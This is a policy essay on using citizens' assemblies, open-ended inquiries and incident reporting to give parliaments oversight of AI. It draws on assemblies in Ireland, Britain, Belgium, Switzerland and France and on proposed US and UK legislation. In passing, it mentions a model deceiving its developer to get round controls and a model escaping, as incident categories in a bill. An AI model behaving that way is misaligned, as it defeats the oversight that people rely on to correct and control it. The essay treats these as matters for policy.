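In Ireland, both houses of the Oireachtas pass a resolution that sets up the assembly and fixes its terms of reference. Within those terms, the members decide their rules and timetable, according to drugsandalcohol.ie, an Irish drugs policy library's website. They broadcast their public sessions online and invite submissions from anyone. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, said assemblies operate independently of the government, though his department provides administrative support.

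The resolution gives an Irish assembly a clear mandate from elected members, but the government decides when to hold one. According to a ministerial answer published by the Oireachtas (2023), the houses agree the terms after the government proposes an assembly. The houses do not have to accept the assembly's recommendations. *Citizens' Assembly on Education*, on the Irish politician's website marcocathasaigh.ie, quotes the then Taoiseach as saying that the report always goes first to a joint committee, which examines it in more detail. Government departments then draft their own responses.

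A British select committee can commission a citizens' assembly without the government's permission. In 2019, six Commons committees jointly commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which sent out 30,000 letters and brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020. Its members considered how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050, not whether it should, because Parliament had already put the target into law. The weakness of this model is its reliance on outside money. The House of Commons paid less than a quarter of the budget of roughly £520,000, and two charitable foundations concerned about climate change paid most of the rest. An AI assembly funded the same way would probably depend on a foundation with strong views on AI, and critics would point this out.

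Since 2021, the Brussels regional parliament has convened committees of 45 residents, drawn by lot, and 15 of its own members. Residents can propose a subject by collecting 1,000 signatures. The first committee dealt with 5G mobile networks. At the end, the residents vote in secret and the politicians vote in public. Politicians who oppose a proposal the residents supported have to explain why. They have also heard the same evidence, so they can't later claim that the residents didn't understand the problem. The politicians may dominate the discussions because they are used to public speaking, and good facilitators can only partly prevent that.

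East Belgium, the country's German-speaking community, made its system permanent in 2019. A citizens' council of 24 people serving 18-month terms chooses the subjects, sets up a separate assembly for each, and then checks what the parliament has done with the results. This is the only one of the five models in which residents control the agenda. That would be useful for AI, because politicians may prefer an assembly on deepfakes to one on whether companies should build superintelligence. But East Belgium has only about 80,000 residents and 25 members of parliament, so its politicians can know many of the people they answer to. Nobody has shown that the system would work as well in a country of 60 million.

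Denmark's consensus conference is the oldest of these models, and the one designed for technology. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held the first in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. About 15 lay people prepared over two weekends and drew up their own questions. They then questioned experts in public for a couple of days, wrote a joint statement and presented it to politicians and the press. The small panel made the conference fairly cheap, and the public questioning gave journalists something to report.

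Its aim of consensus suits frontier AI poorly, because people who disagree about a moratorium can usually agree on a sentence about "responsible development", and a legislator learns nothing from it. The Board also had no protection from budget cuts. It lost its public funding and became an independent foundation in 2012.

The easiest option for a national parliament that wants to start soon is for a select committee to commission the deliberation. Some of the committee's members should sit through the sessions, as members do in Brussels, because they will learn more about public concern by watching 40 people change their minds, or refuse to, than by reading a summary.

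### Switzerland's assembly without a parliament

The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed the procedure. No parliament commissioned the assembly. Its 40 members met over two weekends in November 2025.

On the first day, the participants heard an introduction to how AI works and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they questioned more speakers and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the third day, they cut these to five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and corrected the wording together on a large screen.

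The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although the English version of its report lists 19. Members wanted a new federal office for AI, stronger copyright and an official label for work made by humans. They proposed a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a task force on cybercrime. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person. That last idea is a good example of what lay people can add, because few experts would have put it in an AI strategy.

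Loss of control was a common concern in the survey but hardly features in the proposals. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than said the same about job losses. In their preamble, the members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". But none of their proposals is specifically about testing or restricting the most capable models. Perhaps they thought Switzerland could do little about foreign companies, or perhaps four days on AI in general left too little time. A narrower question would have made the subject harder to avoid.

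The organisers also supplied some of the expertise. Marcel Salathé, of the EPFL AI Center, gave the factual introduction and spoke again the next day, and one of the proposals asks for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Members may well have reached that view on their own, since 57% of the people surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out, so a parliament would do better to have someone with no stake in the answer choose the speakers.

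Nobody had promised the members a reply. The organisers' plan was to publicise the proposals and explore how future debates could use them.

### Belgium's panel of 2024

Belgium's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs), rather than its parliament, organised the Belgian panel. In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, in which national governments negotiate EU law, and the ministry held the panel as part of that role. It chose AI because the subject had become "an extremely hot topic".

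The 60 members met for three weekends between February and April. They began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence, and chose their own themes. The organisers asked for a "vision" instead of recommendations because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly. That was a fair concern, but a vision is much harder to act on or to check later.

The panel produced nine key messages. It wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a robot tax might pay for retraining. It warned that monopolies give a few companies too much power, called deepfakes a serious risk to democracy, and wanted the EU to lead on global agreements. Other messages covered education, research, the environment, Europe's position in the world and keeping humans involved in decisions.

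Members approved all nine messages almost unanimously, but they were voting only on whether each one should go into the report, so a member who had doubts about a message could still vote to include it. One member agreed with the last message but abstained because he felt he had had very little chance to take part in the debate.

Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, are much harsher in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They conclude that the panel helped build support for policies that already suited the big technology companies. By their account, the questions were based on the assumption that AI would keep developing, so members had no real chance to oppose it. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. When a member asked why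 a session on defence had discussed Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator cut the member off. Before the final weekend, the organisers changed some of the speakers to "re-balance" what they saw as too much criticism of AI among the members.

The change of speakers is the most damaging of these points, because it suggests that the organisers had a view on what the members should conclude. The panel also came too late to influence the AI Act, the most important AI law in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met.

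The claim that the panel simply reproduced official policy is weaker. Its warnings about monopolies did not serve Microsoft's interests. According to the Press Club in Brussels, the panel also found a gap between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The organisers seem to have steered the discussion without fully controlling it.

The Belgian members, who had watched demonstrations of useful products, became more favourable to AI. On a five-point scale, their average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Swiss members also ended up more positive. But learning more about AI does not always reassure people. The audience at the Harvard event on superintelligence, who had come to hear about human extinction, became more alarmed in a single evening. An assembly's members base their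 opinions on what they are shown, so those opinions are less valuable if the programme is unbalanced.

Petit and Oleart also draw on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects to citizens' assemblies in principle, arguing that everyone else is expected to defer blindly to a few unelected people. The online magazine Democracy Technologies reports that similar criticism contributed to the British Labour Party's decision, before the last general election, to drop a plan for assemblies. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told the magazine that the aim was not to replace legislators. That is a good answer as long as the results are advisory and the public can see the evidence and arguments behind them, but not if a government uses an assembly's approval to end a debate.

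### Where the proposals stand

Ireland has come closest to holding an assembly on AI with a parliament's authority. In December 2025, its parliament's AI committee published a report recommending an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology". When Dáil Éireann (2026) debated the report on 26 February, the committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, called for the assembly again. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, called an open civic discussion "a really good idea" but did not commit the government to an assembly.

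The committee asked again for a citizens' assembly in its second interim report on 9 June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). James Geoghegan, the deputy chair, argued that earlier assemblies had created momentum on difficult issues. He also cited research by Ireland's National Youth Council, which found that children as young as 13 worry about how AI will affect their job prospects. A week later, answering questions in Dáil Éireann (2026), Micheál Martin said he had proposed a forum in which the government, unions and employers would examine AI's effects on work. He also saw no reason not to consult young people about AI. The forum and the consultation would both be useful, but neither would give a randomly selected group of adults time to study AI.

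In June 2026 the assembly was still only a recommendation, and even a firm promise might not guarantee that it happens on time. In January 2023 the Irish government planned an assembly on the future of education, which was in its programme, but in May 2024 a member of Dáil Éireann (2024) was still asking when it would start. The proposed title, "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", is also too broad. It could cover everything from school tablets to superintelligence, so the Oireachtas would need to choose a much narrower question.

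The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The case for a standing body is strong because AI changes quickly. The Belgian panel finished in April 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and had no way to reconsider its views afterwards. A standing assembly could replace its members regularly and return to a question when the facts changed.

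The proposal came from a one-day event in March 2026 with 99 participants, the same number as in an Irish assembly. But the organisers did not draw them by lot, and most came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups. Thirteen tables wrote policy ideas on cards, and facilitators grouped the cards on a wall. The university then wrote the recommendations, which it says were shaped by the discussions but are not a verbatim record of them. It recommends itself as the assembly's institutional partner. Edinburgh has expertise in public deliberation, but the government should let other organisations compete for the job.

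The British public has so far shown little demand for a citizens' assembly on AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition for one closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, far too few to get a written response. Signing also meant asking the government to enact every recommendation, which may have put some people off, and most people had probably never heard of the petition.

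Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, has focused on the global level. In 2023 it ran a People's Panel on AI, with members from across England, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments.

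The group later set out five options for involving citizens worldwide, based on interviews and workshops in 2024. According to The Living Library's summary, citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, or meet in an independent global assembly. Organisers could also run local dialogues in many countries, gather views through digital platforms, or add AI to deliberations about other subjects. A global assembly would suit a global risk, but it would not be accountable to any parliament. A national parliament could use the other options more easily, and some of them are much cheaper than a full assembly.

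### Cheaper forms

An open online consultation costs the least. A committee publishes questions that anyone can answer, or simply invites emails, as Ireland's AI committee does. The responses can't be taken to represent the public, because respondents choose themselves and campaigns can send in thousands of copies of the same text. Chatbots now make those copies hard to recognise. Respondents also don't have to hear an opposing argument before answering, so the committee gets first reactions, much as it would from a poll, but without the random sample.

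Organisers can save on travel by holding the deliberation online, and they can still select participants at random. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss false information online, including fraudulent advertisements made with AI. They talked in small video groups for a day, which is enough time to compare a few options but hardly enough to question experts about how a company tests a frontier model. People with poor internet connections or no private room at home are less likely to take part.

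A one-day meeting of interested groups, like Edinburgh's, needs less preparation because the participants already know a good deal. But they arrive with positions to defend, and people without an organisation are mostly absent. Edinburgh's report says little about national security and acknowledges that the subject needs separate attention.

Local dialogues could fit into the work members of parliament already do. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a model in which partner organisations would hold discussions under a common framework and combine the findings in one report. If 100 members each held an evening meeting in their constituencies with the same briefing and questions, they could reach several thousand people for the cost of hiring halls and providing refreshments. The results would not be comparable, because the audiences would differ and a member with strong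 opinions could easily influence the participants.

The group also suggests paying to add a question about AI to a deliberation that is already running, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. The members would already be assembled and know how to work together. But they would approach AI in terms of the subject they had come to discuss, so a climate assembly might discuss data centres at length and not mention loss of control.

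Even the best assembly of 40 randomly chosen people may include nobody whom AI has already seriously harmed. An open consultation can find such people, so a committee could run one first and invite some of them to speak to the assembly.

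## Do parliaments act on what citizens' assemblies recommend?

Governments and parliaments usually act on part of what a citizens' assembly recommends, often in a weaker form, and mostly when they already had a reason to. No parliament was waiting for proposals from the Swiss and Belgian assemblies on AI, so the useful evidence comes from assemblies on other subjects, especially climate change in Britain and France and abortion in Ireland.

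### Britain's climate assembly

When Climate Assembly UK published its report in September 2020, the six House of Commons committees that had commissioned the assembly hadn't agreed what to do with the report. Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021) interviewed committee chairs, clerks and civil servants that autumn for *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, an independent evaluation that Parliament had commissioned. One chair admitted that the chairs had done "the promotional stuff" but had never sat down together to decide what came next. Only the business committee had planned an inquiry into the recommendations, though three others were drawing on them in their inquiries by early 2021.

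Some of this was bad luck. A general election in December 2019, a month before the assembly first met, replaced many of the MPs who had wanted it, and then the pandemic took up everyone's time. Other problems came from the design. The report was so long that several chairs and clerks struggled to get through it. To cover more topics, the organisers had split the 108 members into three groups for part of the programme, so only about 35 people voted on some proposals. One interviewee thought it would be hard to convince a minister that such a vote carried much weight.

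Elstub and colleagues judged the UK government's uptake of Climate Assembly UK's recommendations "limited". A minister promised a point-by-point reply but later dropped the idea, according to the House of Commons' *Climate Assembly UK* (2021). The business committee asked again in July 2021, and the government declined (*Government responds to BEIS Committee's Climate Assembly report*). MPs also found that some policies went against the recommendations, including a proposed cut to the tax on air passengers (edie's *UK Government 'not taking the public's views on net-zero transition into account'*).

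The government's account was more positive. BEIS's *Written evidence submitted by the Department of Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* said that many of the recommendations were in line with government policies. Even if this is true, it is poor evidence of influence, because ministers might have adopted the same policies anyway. A survey of civil servants provides better evidence. About two-thirds of respondents planned to use the recommendations in their work, although "use" could mean anything from changing a policy to finding a better way to promote it.

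### Ireland's abortion referendum

Ireland's constitution had protected "the right to life of the unborn" since 1983, which made almost all abortion illegal. In 2016 the government set up an assembly of 99 residents, who spent five weekends on abortion. They recommended replacing the clause with one that let parliament legislate on it. The assembly's chair presented its report to a committee of both houses (Oireachtas, 2017). In May 2018, voters removed the clause by 66.4% to 33.6%, according to the Council of Europe.

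The committee refused to support the assembly's recommendations to allow abortion for socio-economic reasons or for serious but non-fatal foetal abnormalities, The Journal reported. De Londras (2018), in *The Irish Referendum on Abortion*, thought the final proposals were considerably more conservative than the assembly's. But Harris (2018), in *Bridging representative and direct democracy?*, notes that the government sided with the assembly against the committee on one point. The committee had wanted to delete the clause without replacing it, but the government's bill included a replacement.

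The citizens' assembly was one of several influences on Ireland's legalisation of abortion. Opinion polls already showed strong support for change, and the United Nations was pressing for it. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) reports that an independent member whose support the minority government needed had also made the issue a condition of joining it. Jane Suiter, who helped design the Irish assemblies, says it is an exaggeration to claim that they led directly to the reforms (Democracy Technologies, *Citizens' assemblies not made to legislate*). In her account, they let politicians who personally opposed abortion respect what ordinary people had decided.

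The assembly may also have swayed some voters. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) found in an exit poll that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, although age and church attendance mattered most. This is only weak evidence that the assembly changed votes, because people who follow politics closely enough to know about the assembly may differ from other voters in other ways.

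The rest of the Irish record is less impressive. In *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, Doyle and Walsh (2020) counted 28 recommendations for constitutional change from this assembly and an earlier Constitutional Convention. Three led to amendments, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion. In the convention, 85% of members voted to strengthen economic, social and cultural rights. The government worried about the cost and about giving judges power over spending, so it proposed sending the report to a parliamentary committee. The committee had held no hearings on it by 2020. Doyle and Walsh conclude that recommendations succeeded when the public was already interested in change and the parliamentary majority did not deeply object.

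But the convention did better by a looser test than constitutional amendment. By July 2018 there had been at least some progress in eight of the ten areas it considered, according to politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (2018). "Some progress" included referendums that the government had promised but not yet held.

### France's climate convention

In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate would go to parliament, a referendum or the regulators with "no filter". The 150 members made 149 proposals, and he committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. A climate law followed in August 2021, but many of the proposals had changed considerably by then. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train took less than four hours, and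 the law set the limit at two and a half hours.

Counts differ on how many of the proposals France adopted. The activist group European Alternatives found that the government had effectively implemented only 15, about a tenth. In *Climate law analysis*, the consultancy Carbone 4 counted 18 adopted unchanged, 105 adopted in part and 26 left out entirely. The most recent count, which is also the most favourable to the government, is in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025). It found that 20% had been implemented and another 51% had been implemented in modified form.

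These figures differ less than they seem to. All three counts put full adoption at a fifth or less, and partial adoption was common in the two counts that included it. So the main disagreement is over whether a weakened proposal counts as a success, which a percentage can't settle. For example, a flight ban with a shorter limit may still cut some emissions, but a duty that becomes voluntary may achieve nothing.

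Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. Some of the ideas hadn't been part of the political debate before the convention. That is better evidence of influence than anything in the Irish abortion case, where change was already coming.

*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) treats France as a warning about a state making a promise it couldn't keep. Macron could promise to send a bill to parliament, but not that deputies and senators, who hadn't commissioned the convention, would leave it unchanged.

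### The mixed committees in Brussels

The Brussels regional parliament tries to avoid that problem by having 15 of its members deliberate alongside 45 residents. It also tells the residents what has happened to their proposals. Its first committee, on 5G, made 43 recommendations in 2021. Researchers have paid more attention to how these committees deliberate than to what happens to their recommendations, so it is hard to give a Brussels figure to compare with the French ones.

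Research on an earlier Brussels panel helps to explain why such figures are hard to produce. *How Do Mini-Publics Affect Public Policy?* (Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts, 2023) compared the recommendations of a citizens' panel on transport with what policymakers had wanted beforehand and what they did afterwards. Without the first comparison, a researcher would credit the panel with policies the government had already planned.

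Ireland's Constitutional Convention also mixed politicians with citizens, and a third of its members were politicians. In *The Effects of Mixed Membership in a Deliberative Forum* (2020), David Farrell and colleagues found no real sign that the politicians dominated, but the politicians who took part were slightly more liberal than their colleagues. In Brussels, too, the members who take part may be the easiest to persuade. The other 74 members of the parliament haven't heard the evidence, and the regional government can still choose not to act. After the June 2024 election, the parties took more than a year to form a government, and a caretaker administration can't start much new work.

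### What the successful cases had in common

A government's promise to respond to an assembly's recommendations does not guarantee that it will. The resolution that set up the Irish assembly committed the government to answering every recommendation, but Farrell and colleagues found that by October 2018 it had not reacted at all on three of the assembly's five topics. Parliaments can also adopt recommendations without a formal response. In 2016 the Dáil adopted most of the convention's 12 recommendations on Dáil reform, even though they had received none.

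Somebody has to notice when a government breaks its promise, and Alan Renwick, an expert on assemblies who advised the British one, suggested an inexpensive way to do this. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Alan Renwick, Constitution Unit, University College London* proposed bringing the members back after a year to hear the replies to their recommendations and say where they wanted more action. A minister might find it harder to ignore 108 people in person than a written report.

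Members of parliament who take part, or at least watch, are probably more likely to use the results. Elstub and colleagues recommended that every MP on a commissioning committee attend, because people who see the process first-hand are more likely to appreciate its value. Most of the British clerks had attended or sent a colleague, but only a few of the chairs had. Those who went were impressed, though they may have been keener to begin with. Ireland's convention, which included 33 politicians, led to two of the three successful amendments but also made many of the recommendations that produced no change.

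The timing of the decision seems to matter more than either. Irish politicians had to do something about abortion, and the assembly gave them a way to do it. The British climate assembly had an agreed target, but no bill depended on its recommendations, so the committees could come back to the report later.

A referendum forces politicians to put a recommendation to a public vote, but voters may reject it. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia backed an assembly's plan for a new electoral system, but it needed 60% to pass. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality. David Farrell blamed the government, which in his view had largely ignored the assembly's recommendations (DemNext's *What just happened in Ireland?*). Few countries would hold a referendum on a question such as how to test an AI model.

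All of these findings are based on a handful of well-known cases. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) points out that an assembly's effects may take a very long time to appear. A count made after two years could therefore miss some of them.

### Should an assembly be able to decide?

An assembly that could make law itself would not depend on parliament to act on its recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that citizens chosen by lot could legitimately make law. She says elections favour people who are confident, well connected or rich, so most citizens never have a realistic chance of holding power. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and regular rotation gives many more people a turn.

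Landemore also argues that people who approach a problem in different ways can often solve it better than a group of very able people who all think alike, and that a random sample is more varied than a parliament. She doesn't think the lottery is enough by itself. A majority of citizens would have to authorise the system, and people who weren't selected would need ways to put forward proposals and challenge decisions.

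In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects that citizens' assemblies bypass everyone who didn't take part. Supporters claim that a random sample mirrors the public and that learning and discussion improve its opinions. Lafont sees a conflict between these claims, because if discussion improves the members' opinions, the public no longer shares them. People who weren't selected then have no reason to think the assembly decided as they would have, and they can't vote its members out.

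Climate Assembly UK shows the gap that worries Lafont, between members who have deliberated and the rest of the public, who haven't. Over the assembly's six weekends, members' average rating of how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2050 fell from 5.45 to 4.17, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 7 (difficult). In three surveys during 2020, between 37% and 42% of people knew nothing about the assembly.

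Voters already defer to parliament on thousands of clauses they will never read, as a supporter of Landemore could reply, but they can punish a party for the result. Lafont seems right that an assembly shouldn't have the final say without some way for everyone else to refuse. But she would welcome an assembly that challenged the majority's view or put a neglected subject on the agenda.

Ireland's procedure on abortion meets much of her objection, because elected members changed the proposals and the whole electorate could then reject them. It also keeps part of what Landemore values, since people chosen by lot considered the issue first. Some British MPs are blunter, and one committee chair described colleagues asking why anyone needed a citizens' assembly when "That's what Parliament is meant to be". An assembly that only advises doesn't replace Parliament, but a committee would be wise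 to persuade doubtful colleagues before spending money on one.

### Does AI suit the method?

Success on abortion or climate does not show that a citizens' assembly would succeed on AI. Members of the Irish assembly on abortion faced a largely moral question after decades of public argument. Members of the British assembly on climate started from a target set in law and from science that few experts dispute. AI experts, however, disagree about whether the worst danger is real.

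Another difficulty is that AI can change faster than this process moves. Ireland took 19 months to go from setting up the assembly to holding the referendum. The share of research led by Anthropic's own models jumped in only six months. Even on climate, one British committee chair wondered how long the assembly's report would stay relevant.

A standing assembly would cope better with the pace of AI development, but members drop out over time. The Irish assembly needed 152 members to fill 99 seats over 15 months, and only 73 attended the last meeting. Farrell and colleagues thought the lack of payment was an important reason. A standing assembly on AI would need to pay its members properly and replace them in stages.

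When experts disagree, whoever picks the speakers has a great deal of power. Members of the British assembly reported that expert panels did slightly more to change their minds than fellow members did. The Irish organisers sometimes set experts with opposing ethical views against each other, and an AI assembly should do the same with experts who make opposing forecasts.

Members still couldn't tell which forecast was right, so it makes more sense to ask them how much risk is acceptable. As a precedent from industrial safety, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Forty people with no technical training could sensibly debate whether that limit is too high for AI.

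Somebody then has to check whether a model meets the limit, but nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of one. A better question might be whether a company that can't show its model is safe enough should be free to release it, have to wait, or have to stop training. The answer depends on how people weigh a delayed medicine against a danger nobody can measure, and engineers have no special authority on that. Forecasts still matter, because the harm done by waiting depends partly on what the model could do and whether a rival would release one anyway.

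Organisers also have power over the question and how members reach agreement. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, by researchers who observed the French convention, describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. This would be a weakness in an assembly on AI, as it was in Denmark's consensus conferences.

Letting assembly members set their own agenda would reduce the organisers' control, but governments may be less likely to act on the recommendations. Ireland's convention chose the topic of economic and social rights itself, and the government shelved the convention's recommendations. A parliament could set one question that it needs answered for a bill and leave a weekend for other topics the assembly members want to raise.

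Officials can easily dismiss even a well-run assembly by claiming that its members didn't understand the issue. The British assembly was reluctant to rely on carbon capture and storage. A civil servant told Elstub and colleagues that members "probably would have voted for it" if they had realised it would still be necessary. A minister could just as easily say that people who voted to slow AI down hadn't understood competition with China. The organisers of an assembly on AI should therefore put that argument to the members before the vote and publish the members' answer.

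Foreign companies make many of the most important decisions about AI, and this is the hardest problem to design around. Irish voters could change their own constitution, and Britain can cut its own emissions whatever other countries do. Neither country's parliament can stop a training run in California, but each can decide what a company must prove before selling a model at home, which incidents it must report, and what the government should ask for in treaty talks. The French government's preference for incentives suggests that ministers would agree to fund safety research more readily than to impose any of these duties on companies.

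A British assembly on whether anyone should build superintelligence would mostly be advising other countries. If a British assembly instead considered what the AI Security Institute should be able to demand before a model goes on sale in Britain, MPs could put its recommendations into a bill. An American assembly could consider stronger measures, if the US Congress wanted to hear them, because Congress has legal authority over most of the leading companies.

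## How can oversight keep up with AI?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media followed this pattern. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, few legislators could have said what there was to regulate. By 2018, when MPs put out an empty chair for Mark Zuckerberg after he declined to appear before them, Facebook had more than two billion users.

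AI also changes while a parliament is still working on a law. METR, an American research group, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, and a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, the length will double four and a half times in that period, about a 23-fold increase. A law written for models that can do a day's work would first apply to models that can do about a month's work.

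| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |

The table is only a rough guide. METR considers its measurements of the newest models unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks. A model that can handle tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and the trend could slow. But even at the slower rate METR found for the years up to 2025, the length of tasks models can handle would grow sixfold before a law arrived.

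### The case for waiting

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). There are good reasons for patience. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, Congress passed a privacy law that let the police read emails without a full warrant once they had been on a company's server for more than 180 days. Members assumed that people would download any message they wanted to keep. Within 20 years millions of people were keeping all their email online, and the rule made no sense, but Congress didn't repeal it, and a federal appeals court had to intervene in 2010.

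Britain's record also gives some support for waiting. In 2018, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). A law based on that committee's concerns would have covered biased algorithms and the market power of big technology companies, but probably not general-purpose models. Similarly, the European Commission proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT was released, so negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

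Early rules can also burden useful work, especially at small companies that can't afford a compliance department. Legislators can reduce that burden by exempting those companies. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, makes this argument for his frontier AI bill, which imposes its heavier duties only on companies that spend a great deal on AI.

However, legislators who wait don't necessarily use the time. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary from summer 2026, reports that the current Congress had passed only one AI law, which bans sharing non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. In Britain, the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later. Companies kept releasing models in the meantime.

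Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. A duty to report incidents fits this advice, since a parliament could easily repeal it and would learn something while it was in force. But a loss of control over AI may be irreversible, so the advice doesn't justify waiting for proof of that danger. It is more useful for deciding which laws to pass first.

### An inquiry that stays open

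Most select committee inquiries end with a report, after which the members move on. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026 that it plans to keep running after each piece of work ends. It will ask specific questions as they come up, rather than issue one big call for evidence, and choose between hearings, letters, visits and short reports. It also aims to reach ministers and companies before they make decisions. One early task is to compare what witnesses told it with the protections in the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

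The committee's promise to track commitments is probably the most valuable part of the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October how they would respond to a warning about a dangerous model. Keeping the inquiry open lets MPs ask a year later whether anyone gave such a warning and what the company did. A committee that had closed its inquiry would need to start a new one, and might have forgotten what the companies had said.

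An open-ended inquiry also has no deadline, so its members can more easily put off a difficult subject. And it can't outlast the Parliament. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, and a new committee, whose chair might prefer to work on another subject such as steel, would have no obligation to continue the inquiry. The current committee could make its successor less likely to drop the work by publishing a list of every promise and recommendation, with a date for checking each one. The new committee would find that list harder to ignore than an unfinished inquiry.

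### Telling parliament about incidents

Under incident reporting, a company usually tells a government office, and very little may reach legislators. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. This covers loss of control of a model, theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), and a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls. If someone were at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency.

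Congress would get a yearly report, starting by 1 January 2028, that combined the incidents and left out the companies' names. Members could learn that there had been, say, nine losses of control, but not whether one company was responsible for eight of them. They also might not hear about an incident for most of a year. If task lengths double every four months, the models involved would be well out of date by then.

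American nuclear regulation has a better rule. A 1974 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report serious events at nuclear sites to Congress, with the date, place, cause and remedy of each, and to try to tell the public what happened and where within 15 days. For AI, some details would have to stay secret, because a description of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the escape. A company could still report to the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator could then pass the report in confidence to the chair of the relevant committee within a week, and publish a short summary that names the company.

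Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objects that disclosure after the event comes too late. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Reporting can't prevent the incident being reported, but small failures often come before large ones, and members are more likely to agree on reporting than on stronger measures. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win enough support in both parties to survive a veto, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls.

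### A legal basis for the AI Security Institute

Ministers set up the AI Security Institute without an Act of Parliament, so they can change its name, work or budget without one, and they have already renamed and moved it. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a coming AI bill would make it an independent body, but no such bill followed.

The American testing centre is in the same position. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the centre still had no formal authorisation from Congress in June 2026. The draft bill would have written it into law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its current funding. Congress would still have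 had to approve the money each year.

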